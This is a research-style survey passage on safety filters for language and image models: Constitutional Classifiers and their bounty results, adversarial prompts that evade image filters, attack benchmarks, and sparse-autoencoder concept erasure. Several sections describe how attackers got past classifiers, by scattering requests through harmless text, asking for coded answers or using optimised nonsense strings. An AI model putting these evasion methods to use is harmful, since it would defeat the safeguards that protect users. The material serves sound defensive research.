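Qu and colleagues tested the checker on about 10,000 images that they had labelled by hand. They report its F1 score, the harmonic mean of precision (the share of flagged images that are unsafe) and recall (the share of unsafe images that the classifier flags). For sexual content, the checker scored 0.833 on photographs and other real-world images but 0.727 on AI-generated images, the only kind it is meant to judge.

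### Constitutional Classifiers

Anthropic has tested classifiers for language models by offering people money to get past them. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that starts from a "constitution", written rules that list permitted and forbidden kinds of content. A language model without safety training writes example requests and answers for each category, and other automated steps translate, paraphrase and disguise them. The researchers then train two classifiers on the labelled examples. The input classifier checks the request, and the output classifier estimates, after every token of the answer, whether the complete answer will be harmful, so the system can stop an answer partway through.

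Sharma and colleagues mainly targeted universal jailbreaks, which are prompting strategies that extract detailed harmful answers to most questions in a field. They invited 405 people to look for one, offering up to $15,000 per report, and about 183 took an active part. Participants had to get answers to ten forbidden questions about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. They spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more and submitted 113 reports, but none showed a jailbreak that got answers to all ten questions with even half the detail an unguarded model gives.

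This version of the system would also have refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Claude.ai, too much for a usable product. The researchers then built smaller classifiers with a longer list of permitted content and recalibrated thresholds. The new version, which covers chemical weapons, raised refusals by 0.38 percentage points and compute use by 23.7%. It blocked more than 95% of automated jailbreak attempts of kinds it was not trained on, compared with 14% for the unguarded model. The paid attackers never targeted this version, so it would be wrong to combine its low refusal rate with the first version's results against them.

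Sharma and colleagues also measured how much each layer contributes, using a sample of the attackers' prompts. A model without any safety training gave harmful answers to about 16% of them. Ordinary safety training reduced this only to 14%, an input classifier to 2%, and the two classifiers together to 0.5%. The 16% figure is low, probably because the attackers had changed their questions so much to get past the classifiers that the answers were often no longer harmful. The most successful reports succeeded largely because the automated grader gave points for long answers and for answers to innocent-sounding versions of the questions.

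Work on the successor system began with successful attacks. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) report that attackers got past the input classifier by scattering a request through a longer harmless text, and past the output classifier by having the model answer in a code that makes no sense without the request. Such disguises can also make the model's answers worse. On a set of difficult science questions, one lowered Claude Opus 4's accuracy from 74% to 32%, and another lowered it to 49%. This difference suggests that attackers could find disguises that reduce accuracy less.

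Cunningham and colleagues responded with an "exchange" classifier, which judges the answer together with the request. To save computation, they next put a cheap classifier in front of a more accurate one. In the final version, the cheap classifier is a linear probe, a weighted sum of the guarded model's own activations that estimates the probability of harm:

p(harm) = σ(W·ψ + b)

The vector ψ contains the activations from all layers, W and b are learned in training, and σ maps the result to a value between 0 and 1. The probe adds almost no computation because the model has already computed the activations, which the probe reads without changing them. The researchers estimate that a probe for the open model Gemma 3 27B needs about 377,000 operations per token, compared with 8 billion for a small separate classifier. When the probe's score is high, which happened for about 5.5% of traffic,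 a separate classifier also scores the exchange and the system combines both scores.

| System | Added computation (2025 design = 100) | Red-team queries | Serious vulnerabilities | Traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input and output classifiers (2025 design) | 100 | 695,000 | 13 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 226,000 | 2 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage classifier | 27.8 | 569,000 | 5 | 0.036% |
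| Probe, then classifier | 3.5 | 198,000 | 1 | 0.050% |

A serious vulnerability here is an attack that gets the model to answer more than five of eight forbidden questions with at least half the detail an unguarded model would give. The saving in computation is large and easy to verify, but the improvement in robustness is less certain because so few vulnerabilities were found. At the two-stage system's rate, 198,000 queries would uncover 1.7 vulnerabilities on average, so finding only one is no evidence of progress over that system. At the 2025 design's rate, the expected number is still only 3.7. The researchers also changed the questions and the payment rules between rounds, which makes the rates harder to compare. Nobody in the bounty programme found a universal jailbreak for the two-stage system, but experts outside the programme did, after substantial effort and with automated tools.

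### Why adversarial prompts work

A prompt filter has to predict from the text what a generator will produce. The two process the text differently because they have different training data and often different encoders, so the filter can classify a prompt as harmless even when the generator would produce the unsafe concept from it.

Prompts can get past a filter by using wording that is new to it, such as euphemisms, rare synonyms or invented words assembled from several languages. In 2023, Quaye, Parrish and colleagues held a public competition for prompts that seem safe but lead to unsafe pictures (*Adversarial Nibbler*, 2024). Some entrants described a harmless thing that looks like the forbidden one in a picture. A text classifier that passes such a prompt has arguably classified the text correctly. *Robust and Generalizable Safety Steering for Text-to-Image Diffusion Transformers* notes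 more generally that prompt filters rely on the risk being explicit before generation starts.

Nonsense text can work as an adversarial prompt because the denoiser receives text only as vectors, and very different strings can produce similar vectors. An attacker can have a computer search for a string of unrelated tokens whose embedding lies near that of a forbidden prompt. The string contains nothing that a word list would flag. A classifier such as SafeGuider has a better chance of detecting it because it works on the embedding that the denoiser will use. Sparse features of the same embedding can also be used to detect such prompts.

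Nonsense prompts are easier to recognise in the embedding than polite rewordings. Qi and colleagues measured the distance between sets of prompts on a scale where 0 means identical distributions. Nonsense prompts were 0.993 away from harmless captions, and reworded prompts were 0.496 away. Grammar checks can also catch nonsense, but newer attacks evade these checks by using language models to write fluent text, according to *DiSCO* (2026).

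A filter that shares the generator's text encoder may still use a different part of the embedding. SafeGuider classifies only the end marker's vector, whereas the denoiser's cross-attention uses every token's vector. When Qi and colleagues replaced the end marker's vector in a harmful prompt with one from a harmless prompt, the altered embedding passed the classifier. They argue that this doesn't threaten an online service, because users can submit only text and no written prompt produces that combination of vectors.

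Adversarial prompts can also combine harmless parts into a harmful whole. *Adversarial Nibbler* lists "unsafe combination of safe concepts" as an attack category, and some automated attacks use language models to describe the elements of a forbidden picture separately. The scattered requests that got past Anthropic's input classifier work the same way. A filter that scores each part separately has nothing to flag, and stricter thresholds would mostly block innocent uses of the same parts.

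The most demanding attacks look for a prompt that the filter scores as safe but that still makes the generator produce the forbidden content. These aims conflict if the filter measures the same property that makes the generator produce that content. Qi and colleagues tested how strong the conflict is by giving a simulated attacker full knowledge of SafeGuider and varying the weight placed on evading it from 0 to 1. With all the weight on evasion, 7.3% of prompts got past the classifier, but only 13% of those still produced nudity, for an overall success rate of 1%. The most effective weighting raised the success rate to 1.84%, from 0.46% when the attack was not adapted to the filter. Judging from the percentages, the test set had a little over 200 prompts, so the increase is from one successful prompt to about four.

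Other defences have had mixed results. *AEIOU* (2024), which detects unsafe prompts from the text encoder's hidden states, greatly reduced the success of a combined attack. The attack also needed much more memory, and the prompts that got through matched the forbidden target less closely. *PromptSafe* (2025), which adds learned safety embeddings to the prompt, reports that its defence was clearly weaker under an attack aimed at those embeddings. In all three cases the developers designed the attack on their own defence, and an outsider with more time and a stronger motive might do better.

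### Four test sets, and transferred versus adaptive attacks

Four collections of adversarial prompts or attack programs recur in research on image safety, and they assume different kinds of access:

- Ring-A-Bell assumes no access to the target model and builds prompts from a text encoder's representation of the concept, as *No Concept Escapes the Audit* (2026) describes.
- MMA-Diffusion uses the gradients of an openly available text encoder to find prompts whose embeddings resemble forbidden ones, and attackers can then reuse these prompts against other systems.
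- P4D assumes full access to the defended model and searches for prompts that make it behave like the original, undefended model.
- UnlearnDiffAtk also assumes full access and uses the diffusion model itself as an image classifier to guide the search.

*EraseFlow* (2025) calls MMA-Diffusion a black-box attack, meaning one without access to the model's internals, while *DiSCO* calls it a white-box attack, meaning one with that access. Both labels are defensible because the attacker needs the internals of some text encoder to find the prompts, but not those of the system that later receives them.

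How hard a test is also depends on whether the attack is transferred or adaptive. A transferred attack reuses prompts optimised against another model or defence, while an adaptive attack searches anew against the defence under test. Ring-A-Bell and MMA-Diffusion usually serve as transferred attacks. *FlowErase-OPD* (2026), for instance, takes 1,000 ready-made prompts from MMA-Diffusion and three existing Ring-A-Bell sets. P4D and UnlearnDiffAtk are adaptive if researchers run the search again for every defence, as *No Concept Escapes the Audit* does with 40 optimisation steps per attack. If researchers reuse a published list of P4D prompts, P4D becomes a transferred attack. Only the separate test with the simulated attacker shows how SafeGuider handles new attacks, because the P4D figures in the table of filters come from reused prompts.

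Attacks with access to the protected model can succeed much more often than attacks without it. *Weeding Out Bad Seeds* (2026) tested both kinds on Receler, a method that suppresses concepts through small trained modules attached to the otherwise unchanged denoiser. Ring-A-Bell prompts, made without access, produced nudity in 1.38% of cases, while UnlearnDiffAtk, which had access, succeeded in 19.14%. The two attacks also differ in method, so access may not explain the whole gap. Still, the Ring-A-Bell figure alone would suggest that the concept was almost gone. An adaptive attack's success rate is only a minimum estimate of the model's vulnerability, because a longer search or a better attack may succeed more often.

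### Classifiers that judge the result

Output classifiers seem to avoid the problem of adversarial prompts because they judge the picture itself. A classifier that checks for nudity can ignore whether the prompt was a euphemism, a nonsense string or a clever combination. Pictures also seem easier to judge than prompts. In the quality checks for *Adversarial Nibbler*, 14 trained raters agreed with the reference labels for 92% of the images but only 82% of the prompts.

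An output classifier works regardless of the prompt's wording, but it covers only the harms its developers chose. The Stable Diffusion safety checker let through only 7.4% of Ring-A-Bell's sexual prompts, fewer than OpenAI's text filter did, but it let through 53.1% of MMA-Diffusion prompts and 93.6% of the Ring-A-Bell prompts for violence and other non-sexual themes. These rates count everything that passed the checker, so some of the pictures may have been harmless. This can't explain much of the 93.6%, however, because Ring-A-Bell's violence prompts produce violent pictures almost every time on the unprotected model. The checker misses such pictures because it has no stored concepts suited to violence.

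Qu and colleagues found that image classifiers also often miss nudity in paintings and in grids of small pictures, both common in AI-generated images. They took 17 photographs that three classifiers had judged correctly and made versions styled as oil paintings or arranged in grids. The classifiers made more errors as the style grew stronger or the grid larger. Larger models help only moderately. GPT-4V, a general-purpose model that accepts images, scored 0.847 on sexual content compared with 0.785 for the safety checker, and at the time it cost about $20 and took 50 minutes per 1,000 images. Disagreement between people also limits how well any classifier can match human judgement, and the three researchers who labelled the images reached only moderate agreement (0.47, where 1 is perfect agreement).

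A language model's coded answer can look harmless unless it is read alongside the request, so Anthropic's newer classifiers evaluate the two together. Image classifiers need the request less, because a picture has to show the forbidden content to be useful to the person who asked for it. However, a text classifier can stop a harmful answer after a few words, while a checker for finished pictures acts only after the whole image has been generated. It also can't turn an unsafe picture into a safe one.

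Providers can combine prompt and output classifiers, but outsiders know little about how well the combinations in commercial image services work. *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses on Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* puts the safeguards of Midjourney and DALL·E 3 in a separate category because researchers can't examine them directly. Researchers can only submit prompts and see the results, so they can't tell whether a filter, the model's training or chance prevented an unsafe picture.

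*Concept Acupuncturist* (Xiahou, Qin and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes online services, where an attacker can only send prompts, from published models, where the attacker controls the whole program. A classifier can be a serious obstacle in an online service, but an attacker who has downloaded the model can delete the classifier and needs no adversarial prompt.

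## Concept Steerers: sparse features in the text encoder

Concept Steerers (Kim and Ghadiyaram, 2025) edits the text embedding before it reaches the denoiser, so a request for a nude still produces a picture. A safety classifier, by contrast, leaves the generator unchanged. On the usual nudity tests for Stable Diffusion 1.4, Concept Steerers lets through much less nudity than a negative prompt does. It is harder to tell how much of this gain comes from sparse features, because the method also changes other things.

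### From a phrase to a shift

The autoencoder reads the residual stream at layer 10 of the 12-layer text encoder. Kim and Ghadiyaram trained it once, on the I2P prompts, with k = 32 and 3,072 features.

To suppress a concept, a developer describes it in a phrase. For nudity the researchers used nine terms, among them "naked", "topless" and "buttocks", and for violence just "violence, blood". The text encoder turns the phrase into vectors x_C, the autoencoder converts these into feature values, and the decoder turns the scaled values into a shift:

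x_steered = x + W_dec(λ · ENC(x_C))

A negative steering strength λ suppresses the concept and a positive one adds it, so the same formula can make a car blue or turn a close-up of a dog into a full-body view. The text encoder's last two layers then process the shifted vectors as usual.

The procedure uses every feature that responds to the phrase, in proportion to its response, rather than one hand-picked "nudity feature". A phrase about naked bodies probably also activates features for people and skin. Kim and Ghadiyaram switch off TopK when they steer because they found that it removed information they needed. More than 32 features per token can therefore contribute, so the shift may not be sparse.

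Both x and x_C have one row per token position, and the formula adds them row by row, so the third token of the phrase changes the third token of the prompt, whatever that token is.

### One shift for every prompt

In the formula, the shift applied to the prompt x depends only on the phrase and λ, so every prompt gets the same shift.

Suppose the phrase has the vector (1.1, 0.8) in the toy autoencoder from the first section. The responses are 0.4 for "person", 0.9 for "nudity" and 0.3 for "beach", and TopK would have dropped the "beach" response. Decoding all three gives (0.94, 1.02), and multiplying by λ = −0.5 gives a shift of (−0.47, −0.51).

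| Prompt | Before | After | Nudity feature before | Nudity feature after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nude person | (2.6, 0.8) | (2.13, 0.29) | 0.9 | 0.26 |
| Clothed person | (2.0, 0) | (1.53, −0.51) | 0 | 0 |
| Landscape | (0.3, 0) | (−0.17, −0.51) | 0 | 0 |

All three vectors move by 0.69, although only the first contains any nudity. At λ = −0.7, the nudity feature in the first row falls to 0.01, but the landscape vector moves by 0.97. A plain negative prompt also affects images that would not have contained nudity.

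A developer could avoid editing harmless prompts by checking each prompt for the target concept before erasing it. *Sparse Autoencoder as a Zero-Shot Classifier for Concept Erasing* (2025) uses a sparse autoencoder for this check.

### What the autoencoder adds to the phrase

A simpler method would subtract the phrase's embedding directly. The difference between the two is easy to write down. Decoding the phrase's features without the offset b_pre gives the phrase's embedding minus that offset and minus the reconstruction error e, so

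x_steered = x + λ(x_C − b_pre − e)

The autoencoder therefore filters the phrase's embedding, removing an offset common to all inputs and whatever part of the embedding its features can't rebuild. Removing the offset makes sense because subtracting half of a raw embedding would also subtract half of what all text embeddings have in common.

Kim and Ghadiyaram compared their method with three simpler versions on P4D prompts: the raw phrase embedding, the embedding without the offset, and the embedding without the error. All three left some nudity or degraded the pictures, and the researchers concluded that a linear approximation can't replace their formula. Their evidence is example pictures, with no success rates. The conclusion is too strong, because removing both the offset and the error gives exactly the same result as the full formula, however nonlinear the encoder is. The examples suggest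 that both corrections matter. A stronger test would have used a baseline with no autoencoder, such as the phrase's embedding minus the average embedding of ordinary prompts.

### A negative prompt inside the steerer

The released code adds the shift to the prompt's vectors and also subtracts it from the vectors of the empty string used in classifier-free guidance, a step the formula leaves out. When λ is negative, this removes nudity from the prompt's vectors and adds it to the empty string's, which then work much like a negative prompt. The documentation for a later reimplementation of Kim and Ghadiyaram's method describes the same step, with the sign of the strength reversed.

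For a rough estimate, suppose the shift changes each of the denoiser's two predictions by δ, down for the prompt and up for the empty string. At a guidance scale of 7.5, the change to the prompt lowers the combined prediction by 7.5δ and the change to the empty string lowers it by 6.5δ, for a total of 14δ. Nearly half the effect would then come from the built-in negative guidance. A real denoiser doesn't respond this linearly, and Kim and Ghadiyaram don't report testing either change alone. Their comparison with a negative prompt therefore partly compares negative guidance alone with negative guidance plus an edited prompt.

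The second change has no effect in models that run without classifier-free guidance. For Flux, Kim and Ghadiyaram show example pictures but no success rates.

### Results on Stable Diffusion 1.4

The table gives the percentage of images in which NudeNet detected nudity at a threshold of 0.45, first for I2P, then averaged over four adversarial sets, then for each of those sets. FID and the CLIP score were computed on 10,000 images generated from everyday captions. SAFREE filters toxic tokens out of the prompt's embedding, and TraSCE refines negative prompting with an extra gradient computation. RECE and MACE change the model's weights, MACE through training.

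| Control | I2P | Average of four | Ring-A-Bell | MMA-Diffusion | P4D | UnlearnDiffAtk | FID | CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 17.80 | 88.05 | 88.10 | 95.70 | 98.70 | 69.70 | 16.71 | 31.3 |
| Negative prompt | 0.74 | 26.98 | 31.68 | 44.44 | 24.00 | 7.80 | 18.33 | 30.1 |
| SAFREE | 1.45 | 33.52 | 46.31 | 36.40 | 40.82 | 10.56 | 19.32 | 30.1 |
| TraSCE | 0.45 | 5.75 | 1.75 | 16.60 | 3.97 | 0.70 | 17.41 | 29.9 |
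| Concept Steerers | 0.36 | 4.28 | 7.02 | 6.00 | 1.99 | 2.11 | 18.67 | 30.8 |
| RECE | 0.72 | 11.40 | 4.91 | 13.30 | 21.77 | 5.63 | 17.74 | 30.2 |
| MACE | 1.51 | 1.68 | 0.70 | 0.50 | 2.72 | 2.82 | 16.80 | 28.7 |

The published average for the unprotected model is 87.05%, but its four scores average 88.05%. The margins in Kim and Ghadiyaram's text don't match their table either. They claim an advantage of 1.23 percentage points over TraSCE, 20.01 over SAFREE and 4.48 over RECE, while the averages give 1.47, 29.24 and 7.12. These errors all understate the method's lead. More importantly, the abstract presents the 20.01-point advantage as the main result, although SAFREE does worse on these sets than a plain negative prompt.

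On ordinary I2P prompts, the steerer and the negative prompt are both very effective. Out of 4,703 prompts, about 17 produced nudity with the steerer and about 35 with the negative prompt, compared with about 837 for the unprotected model. The gap between the two methods is much wider on adversarial prompts, and it is large in all four sets.

The steerer's lead over TraSCE is less secure. The steerer does better on MMA-Diffusion and P4D but worse on Ring-A-Bell and UnlearnDiffAtk. Without MMA-Diffusion, TraSCE would have the lower average, at 2.1% against 3.7%. Some of these gaps also amount to very few pictures. UnlearnDiffAtk has 142 prompts, so the scores correspond to three pictures for the steerer and one for TraSCE. On P4D, which has 151 prompts, they correspond to three for the steerer and six for TraSCE.

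Kim and Ghadiyaram describe their average as the best overall, but MACE's is lower. MACE's lower average comes with the worst CLIP score in the table, which means its images match their captions less well, though its FID is close to the unprotected model's.

The table omits a stronger prompt-level method, Concept Removal Guidance. It scored almost as well as Concept Steerers on P4D and worse on MMA-Diffusion, but its evaluation used a different NudeNet threshold, so the two methods can't be ranked without testing them together.

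The steerer is much less effective against violence. Of 750 adversarial prompts for violent pictures, 43.7% still succeeded, and the strongest setting of Safe Latent Diffusion blocked slightly more. When the autoencoder was trained on layer 8 instead of layer 10, 83.9% succeeded.

### Strength, speed and picture quality

A larger negative λ removed more nudity from the I2P pictures at every step that Kim and Ghadiyaram tried:

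| λ | −0.1 | −0.2 | −0.3 | −0.4 | −0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pictures with nudity | 2.59% | 1.23% | 0.87% | 0.60% | 0.36% |

This is a graded control in the sense defined earlier. The ranking also depends on the setting, since the steerer does worse than the plain negative prompt at −0.3 and worse than TraSCE at −0.4. The best score came at the strongest setting tested, so a stronger one might have scored lower still.

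The method is fast because it edits the text embedding and adds no work to the denoising steps. On one graphics card, generating an image took 3.16 seconds with the steerer, 3.02 without control, 4.24 with SAFREE and 15.62 with TraSCE. The claimed fivefold speed-up is over TraSCE. The timing test didn't include a plain negative prompt, but that needs no extra run of the denoiser, so the steerer should be no faster.

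To check whether nudity steering damaged harmless pictures, Kim and Ghadiyaram showed 22 volunteers pairs made with and without it, based on 50 randomly chosen examples. The volunteers preferred the steered picture in 44.7% of cases, the original in 44.9%, and neither in the rest. They judged only which picture looked better, so the result doesn't show whether the steered picture still matched its prompt. The CLIP score, a better measure of that, fell only from 31.3 to 30.8. FID rose from 16.71 to 18.67, slightly more than with the negative prompt. The researchers acknowledge that stronger steering can change objects that should stay the same, such as the style of a bench when they add winter weather to a scene.

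### How robust is it to attacks?

Kim and Ghadiyaram used λ = −0.5 for I2P and −0.7 for the adversarial sets. A deployed system can't choose λ this way because incoming prompts aren't labeled as attacks. It would have to apply −0.7 to every prompt, and the study doesn't separately report how much that setting degrades harmless images.

Another weakness of the I2P score is that the autoencoder was trained on the I2P prompts, and the layer, the number of features and λ were compared on the same prompts. Training used no labels, so the autoencoder never learned which prompts produce nudity, but choosing settings by their test score still tends to make the result look better than it would on new prompts. Changing the number of features had little effect, with scores between 0.36% and 0.53%, but other layers gave scores between 0.45% and 3.85%. The adversarial prompts were not used in training,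 so the low rates on them are more impressive than the I2P score.

However, none of the attacks targeted the steerer. All four prompt sets are fixed, and the P4D prompts came from attacks on ESD and Safe Latent Diffusion. The 4.28% average therefore measures only resistance to transferred attacks.

An adaptive attack would be easy to set up. P4D and UnlearnDiffAtk both need gradients from the protected model, and adding a constant to its activations doesn't interfere with gradients. An attacker who knows the shift can also aim for an embedding that compensates for it. In the toy example, steering would move a prompt at (3.07, 1.31) to (2.6, 0.8), the nude prompt's original position. Finding out whether any string of real tokens produces such an embedding would require a search.

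Mansi, Marzari and Leofante (2026), in *Certifying Concept Unlearning in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, ran a search attack on three versions of the fast model SD-Turbo, each protected by a method other than the steerer, with budgets of 100 to 10,000 queries. No attack succeeded at 100 queries. At 10,000, the average success rate was 8% for ESD, 65% for UCE (a direct weight edit) and 60% for TraSCE, and the rates were still rising. TraSCE had looked almost as robust as the steerer against fixed prompts, so the steerer's low scores are weak evidence of how it would fare in such a search.

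### A rerun with unusable pictures

In *eval-unlearn*, Mansi, Raghavan and colleagues (2026) released a software library that runs twelve removal methods on shared tests. Concept Steerers comes last overall on the library's *Eval-Unlearn Leaderboard*. Its attack success rate is zero on I2P, Ring-A-Bell and MMA-Diffusion, but its CLIP score is 15.62, compared with 26.35 for MACE, which is low enough that the pictures have little to do with their prompts. TraSCE is similar, with no successful attacks and a CLIP score of 16.69.

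The likely cause is that the steering strength was set too high. The leaderboard doesn't show the setting, but the library's default is 1.0, twice what Kim and Ghadiyaram used on I2P. Its documentation suggests 5 or 10 if nudity persists, though it also warns that very large values degrade pictures. The scores of zero are also weak evidence, because the steps between methods' scores suggest only about 50 prompts for I2P and about a dozen for each of the other two sets. The rerun therefore doesn't refute the published results, but it shows that a generator can have a low attack rate because it no longer follows its prompts.

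### Counterfactual Feature Steering

A constant shift is especially a problem when the target resembles things the model should still draw. For example, a developer may want a model to stop drawing Barack Obama but keep drawing Joe Biden. *Counterfactual Feature Steering for Adjacency-Preserving Identity Unlearning* (Shivam, Adjeroh and colleagues, 2026) measures how much of the target each token contains and removes only that much.

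They train a sparse autoencoder on layer 9 of the same text encoder, using 4,000 prompts about 100 celebrities. For each target, they compare feature values in prompts that name the person with values in all other prompts. They keep the 48 features that best separate the two groups, and the difference between the group averages gives a direction d of length 1 in feature space at each token position. When a user sends a prompt, the method computes

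α = max((z − μ_other) · d, 0)

x_new = x − s · α · W_dec d

Here z holds the token's feature values, μ_other is the average over prompts that don't name the target, and s is a strength between 0 and 1. At s = 1, the method removes all of the measured excess over μ_other. A token with no excess stays unchanged.

In the toy example, let d be the nudity feature alone and its average in other prompts be zero. The nude prompt has α = 0.9 and moves to (2.06, 0.08). The clothed person and the landscape have α = 0 and don't move. A more explicit prompt would get a larger correction.

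Shivam and colleagues removed eight celebrities in turn and checked four similar people for each, plus nine generic prompts. Their main score is the relative drop in CLIP score on the target's prompts minus the drop on the others. With each method at full strength, Concept Steerers lowered the target's CLIP score by 48% and the others' by 45%, while Counterfactual Feature Steering lowered them by 31% and 1%. Full strength is an unfair setting for Concept Steerers, which has no upper limit, and at its best setting it came close on the main score, with 0.279 against 0.296. The gap was still large on a face-recognition version of the score, where Concept Steerers got −0.077 and Counterfactual Feature Steering got 0.636. The negative value means that the faces of similar people changed more than the target's face.

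Face similarity is an imperfect measure of removal. After removal, the target's face had a similarity of 0.16 to the face that the unmodified model generates, while the faces of similar people had a similarity of 0.76. But even the unmodified model's own pictures of one person have a similarity of only 0.15 to 0.66 across different prompts, so a low similarity doesn't prove that anything was removed for the least consistent celebrities.

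The method also responds to descriptions that don't name the person. "CEO of Tesla" produced 63% of the signal that Elon Musk's name did, and "Founded SpaceX" produced 55%. The correction is proportional to the signal, so an indirect description gets a smaller correction than the name.

For nudity, Shivam and colleagues trained a separate autoencoder on the I2P prompts. With their method, Counterfactual Feature Steering, nudity appeared in 0.47% of I2P pictures, an average of 8.1% of Ring-A-Bell pictures and 17.5% of MMA-Diffusion pictures. Their figures for the unmodified model and for ESD match those of Kim and Ghadiyaram exactly, so it is reasonable to compare these results with the earlier table. Concept Steerers did slightly better on the first two sets and much better on MMA-Diffusion, where nudity appeared in 6.0% of pictures. One plausible reason is that Counterfactual Feature Steering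 relies on detection, which fails when a disguised prompt doesn't activate the chosen features, whereas Concept Steerers applies a constant shift to every prompt. Concept Steerers may also benefit from using both guidance branches, because Counterfactual Feature Steering edits only the user's prompt. Even so, Counterfactual Feature Steering did far better than the plain negative prompt on both adversarial sets, which suggests that editing the prompt's activations can work without built-in negative guidance.

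Shivam and colleagues also tested the same proportional correction without an autoencoder, applying it directly to the layer's activations. This kind of comparison is missing for Concept Steerers. The version without the autoencoder erased the target slightly better (0.399 against 0.387) and had a higher main score (0.391 against 0.381). The autoencoder version better preserved other people's faces, with a similarity of 0.848 against 0.722. The comparison covered only celebrities, so it doesn't show whether an autoencoder also makes nudity removal more selective.

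## SAeUron and SAEmnesia: sparse features in the image generator

Concept Steerers edits the prompt's embedding before the denoiser starts, but the embedding doesn't fully determine what the picture will show. The same embedding of a prompt about a "beautiful" woman can lead to a nude from one sample of random noise and a clothed figure from another. The denoiser's activations change as the picture forms, and each location has its own vector. By editing these vectors, a developer can in principle change only the part of the picture that shows the unwanted concept.

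Surkov and colleagues trained the first sparse autoencoders for this purpose on SDXL Turbo. They picked the four cross-attention blocks that most influenced the picture and trained one autoencoder per block, using 1.5 million captions. They found that one block mainly handles composition, another adds or changes objects and details, and a third controls colour, background and style. The autoencoders were trained on one-step generation but also worked in the ordinary SDXL model with 20 steps. That model uses classifier-free guidance, and adding a feature to both of the denoiser's predictions largely cancelled its effect. The researchers therefore added it to the prediction with the prompt and subtracted it from the one without, much as the released code for Concept Steerers does.

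### How SAeUron removes a concept

In *SAeUron*, Cywiński and Deja (2025) used sparse autoencoder features to remove concepts from Stable Diffusion. They disabled the cross-attention blocks one at a time and found that one block mattered most for objects and another for style. They trained an autoencoder for each of these two blocks, with 20,480 features and k = 32, on activations from every denoising step, treating each location as a separate example. Training used no labels and took 28 hours for the object block and 59 for the style block on one graphics card.

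To find the features for a concept c, the method compares pictures with and without it at each step:

score(i) = mᵢ(c) / Σⱼ mⱼ(c) − mᵢ(other) / Σⱼ mⱼ(other)

Here mᵢ(c) is the average value of feature i on pictures that show the concept, and mᵢ(other) is its average on the rest. Dividing by the sums turns the averages into shares of total activity, so a feature that is strong everywhere doesn't rank high. The table applies the formula to the toy autoencoder, using invented averages.

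| Feature | Average on nudes | Share | Average on other pictures | Share | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Person" | 2.0 | 0.50 | 1.2 | 0.40 | 0.10 |
| "Nudity" | 1.0 | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| "Beach" | 1.0 | 0.25 | 1.8 | 0.60 | −0.35 |

Cywiński and Deja needed one feature per denoising step for a style and an average of 1.9 for an object. A simple classifier using only these features could identify the object at most of the steps, even when the features came from the denoiser's run without the prompt. The features therefore respond to the image as well as to the prompt.

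During generation, the method changes a selected feature only where its value exceeds its average over all validation pictures:

zᵢ → γ · mᵢ(c) · zᵢ, if zᵢ > mᵢ(all)

The negative multiplier γ sets the steering strength. The decoder then rebuilds the activation, and the method adds back the reconstruction error, which matters because the autoencoders leave 18–20% of the variance unexplained.

In the toy case, suppose mᵢ(all) is 0.5 for nudity. The nude prompt's value of 0.9 passes the gate, and γ = −1 turns it into −0.9, which moves the activation from (2.6, 0.8) to (1.52, −0.64). A landscape's activation stays unchanged, whereas the constant shift in Concept Steerers would move it. But the gate also ignores any location where the feature is active but below average, so faint or disguised traces of the concept get through.

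Cywiński and Deja use a much larger negative multiplier, −20, for flowers, horses and trees. In the toy case this gives (−8.74, −14.32), a vector six times as long as the original. Cassano and colleagues documented in *Look But Don't Touch* that out-of-distribution activations of this kind can cause visible image artifacts.

### What SAEmnesia and SAEParate change

Nothing in SAeUron's training requires a concept to have its own feature. "Flowers" can be spread over many features, and cats and dogs can share one. Cassano, Renzulli and colleagues (2026), in *SAEmnesia*, address the first problem with labels. They start from an autoencoder trained in the usual way and assign each of 20 objects and 50 styles to its highest-scoring feature. They then continue training with an additional loss for every concept named in the prompt:

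loss = −log σ(v_c)

The number v_c is the assigned feature's response before TopK. The function σ maps it to a value between 0 and 1, so the loss is small when the feature responds strongly. Two more penalties discourage feature activity in general and correlations between object features and style features. For "flowers", the top score rose from 0.0166 to 0.0404. To remove an object, a developer has to edit only one feature.

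However, the labels are crude because they come from the prompt and apply to every location, so a patch of background in a picture of a bear also counts as "bear". The correlation penalty also doesn't apply between two objects. Cats and dogs shared their most active feature at 10 denoising steps in SAeUron, and they share it at as many steps in the final version of SAEmnesia.

SAEParate, the method of Kim, Jung and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangled Sparse Representations for Concept-Separated Diffusion Unlearning*, targets this kind of overlap. A concept may still use several features, but training makes its pattern of features differ from those of other concepts. For each picture, the method averages the feature values over all locations, giving more weight to those where cross-attention to the concept's words is strong. It scales the result to length 1 and calls for a low value of

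loss = −log [ exp(u·u⁺/τ) / Σ exp(u·u′/τ) ]

where u is the picture's vector, u⁺ belongs to another picture of the same concept, and the sum covers all other pictures in the batch. The constant τ is 0.07. The loss falls when pictures of the same concept have similar vectors and pictures of different concepts don't.

Kim and colleagues also added a layer to the encoder, which helped only when combined with the contrastive loss. On a reduced training set, an ordinary autoencoder removed the target object in 58% of cases. The contrastive loss alone raised this to 84%, the extra layer alone lowered it to 48%, and the combination raised it to 96%. With equal weight on every location, the combination reached only 79%, so the background does seem to interfere with training. The modified autoencoder reconstructs activations somewhat less accurately, leaving 21.7% of the variance unexplained instead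 of 17.2%.

### Object removal on UnlearnCanvas

UnlearnCanvas, a 2024 benchmark, combines 20 objects with 50 artistic styles in prompts such as "An image of Bears in Cubism style". It supplies a version of Stable Diffusion 1.5 fine-tuned to draw them all, and classifiers that identify the object and style in a picture. Each unlearning method gets three percentage scores: how often the classifier no longer recognises the target object, how often it still recognises the other objects, and how often it still recognises the styles.

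| Method | Where it acts | Target removed | Other objects kept | Styles kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESD | Weights | 92.15% | 55.78% | 44.23% |
| UCE | Weights | 94.31% | 39.35% | 34.67% |
| SalUn | Weights | 86.91% | 96.35% | 99.59% |
| SEOT | Text embedding | 23.25% | 95.57% | 82.71% |
| SAeUron | Denoiser activations | 87.16% | 85.57% | 74.14% |
| SAEmnesia | Denoiser activations | 94.65% | 91.39% | 88.48% |
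| SAEParate | Denoiser activations | 95.20% | 95.91% | 94.26% |

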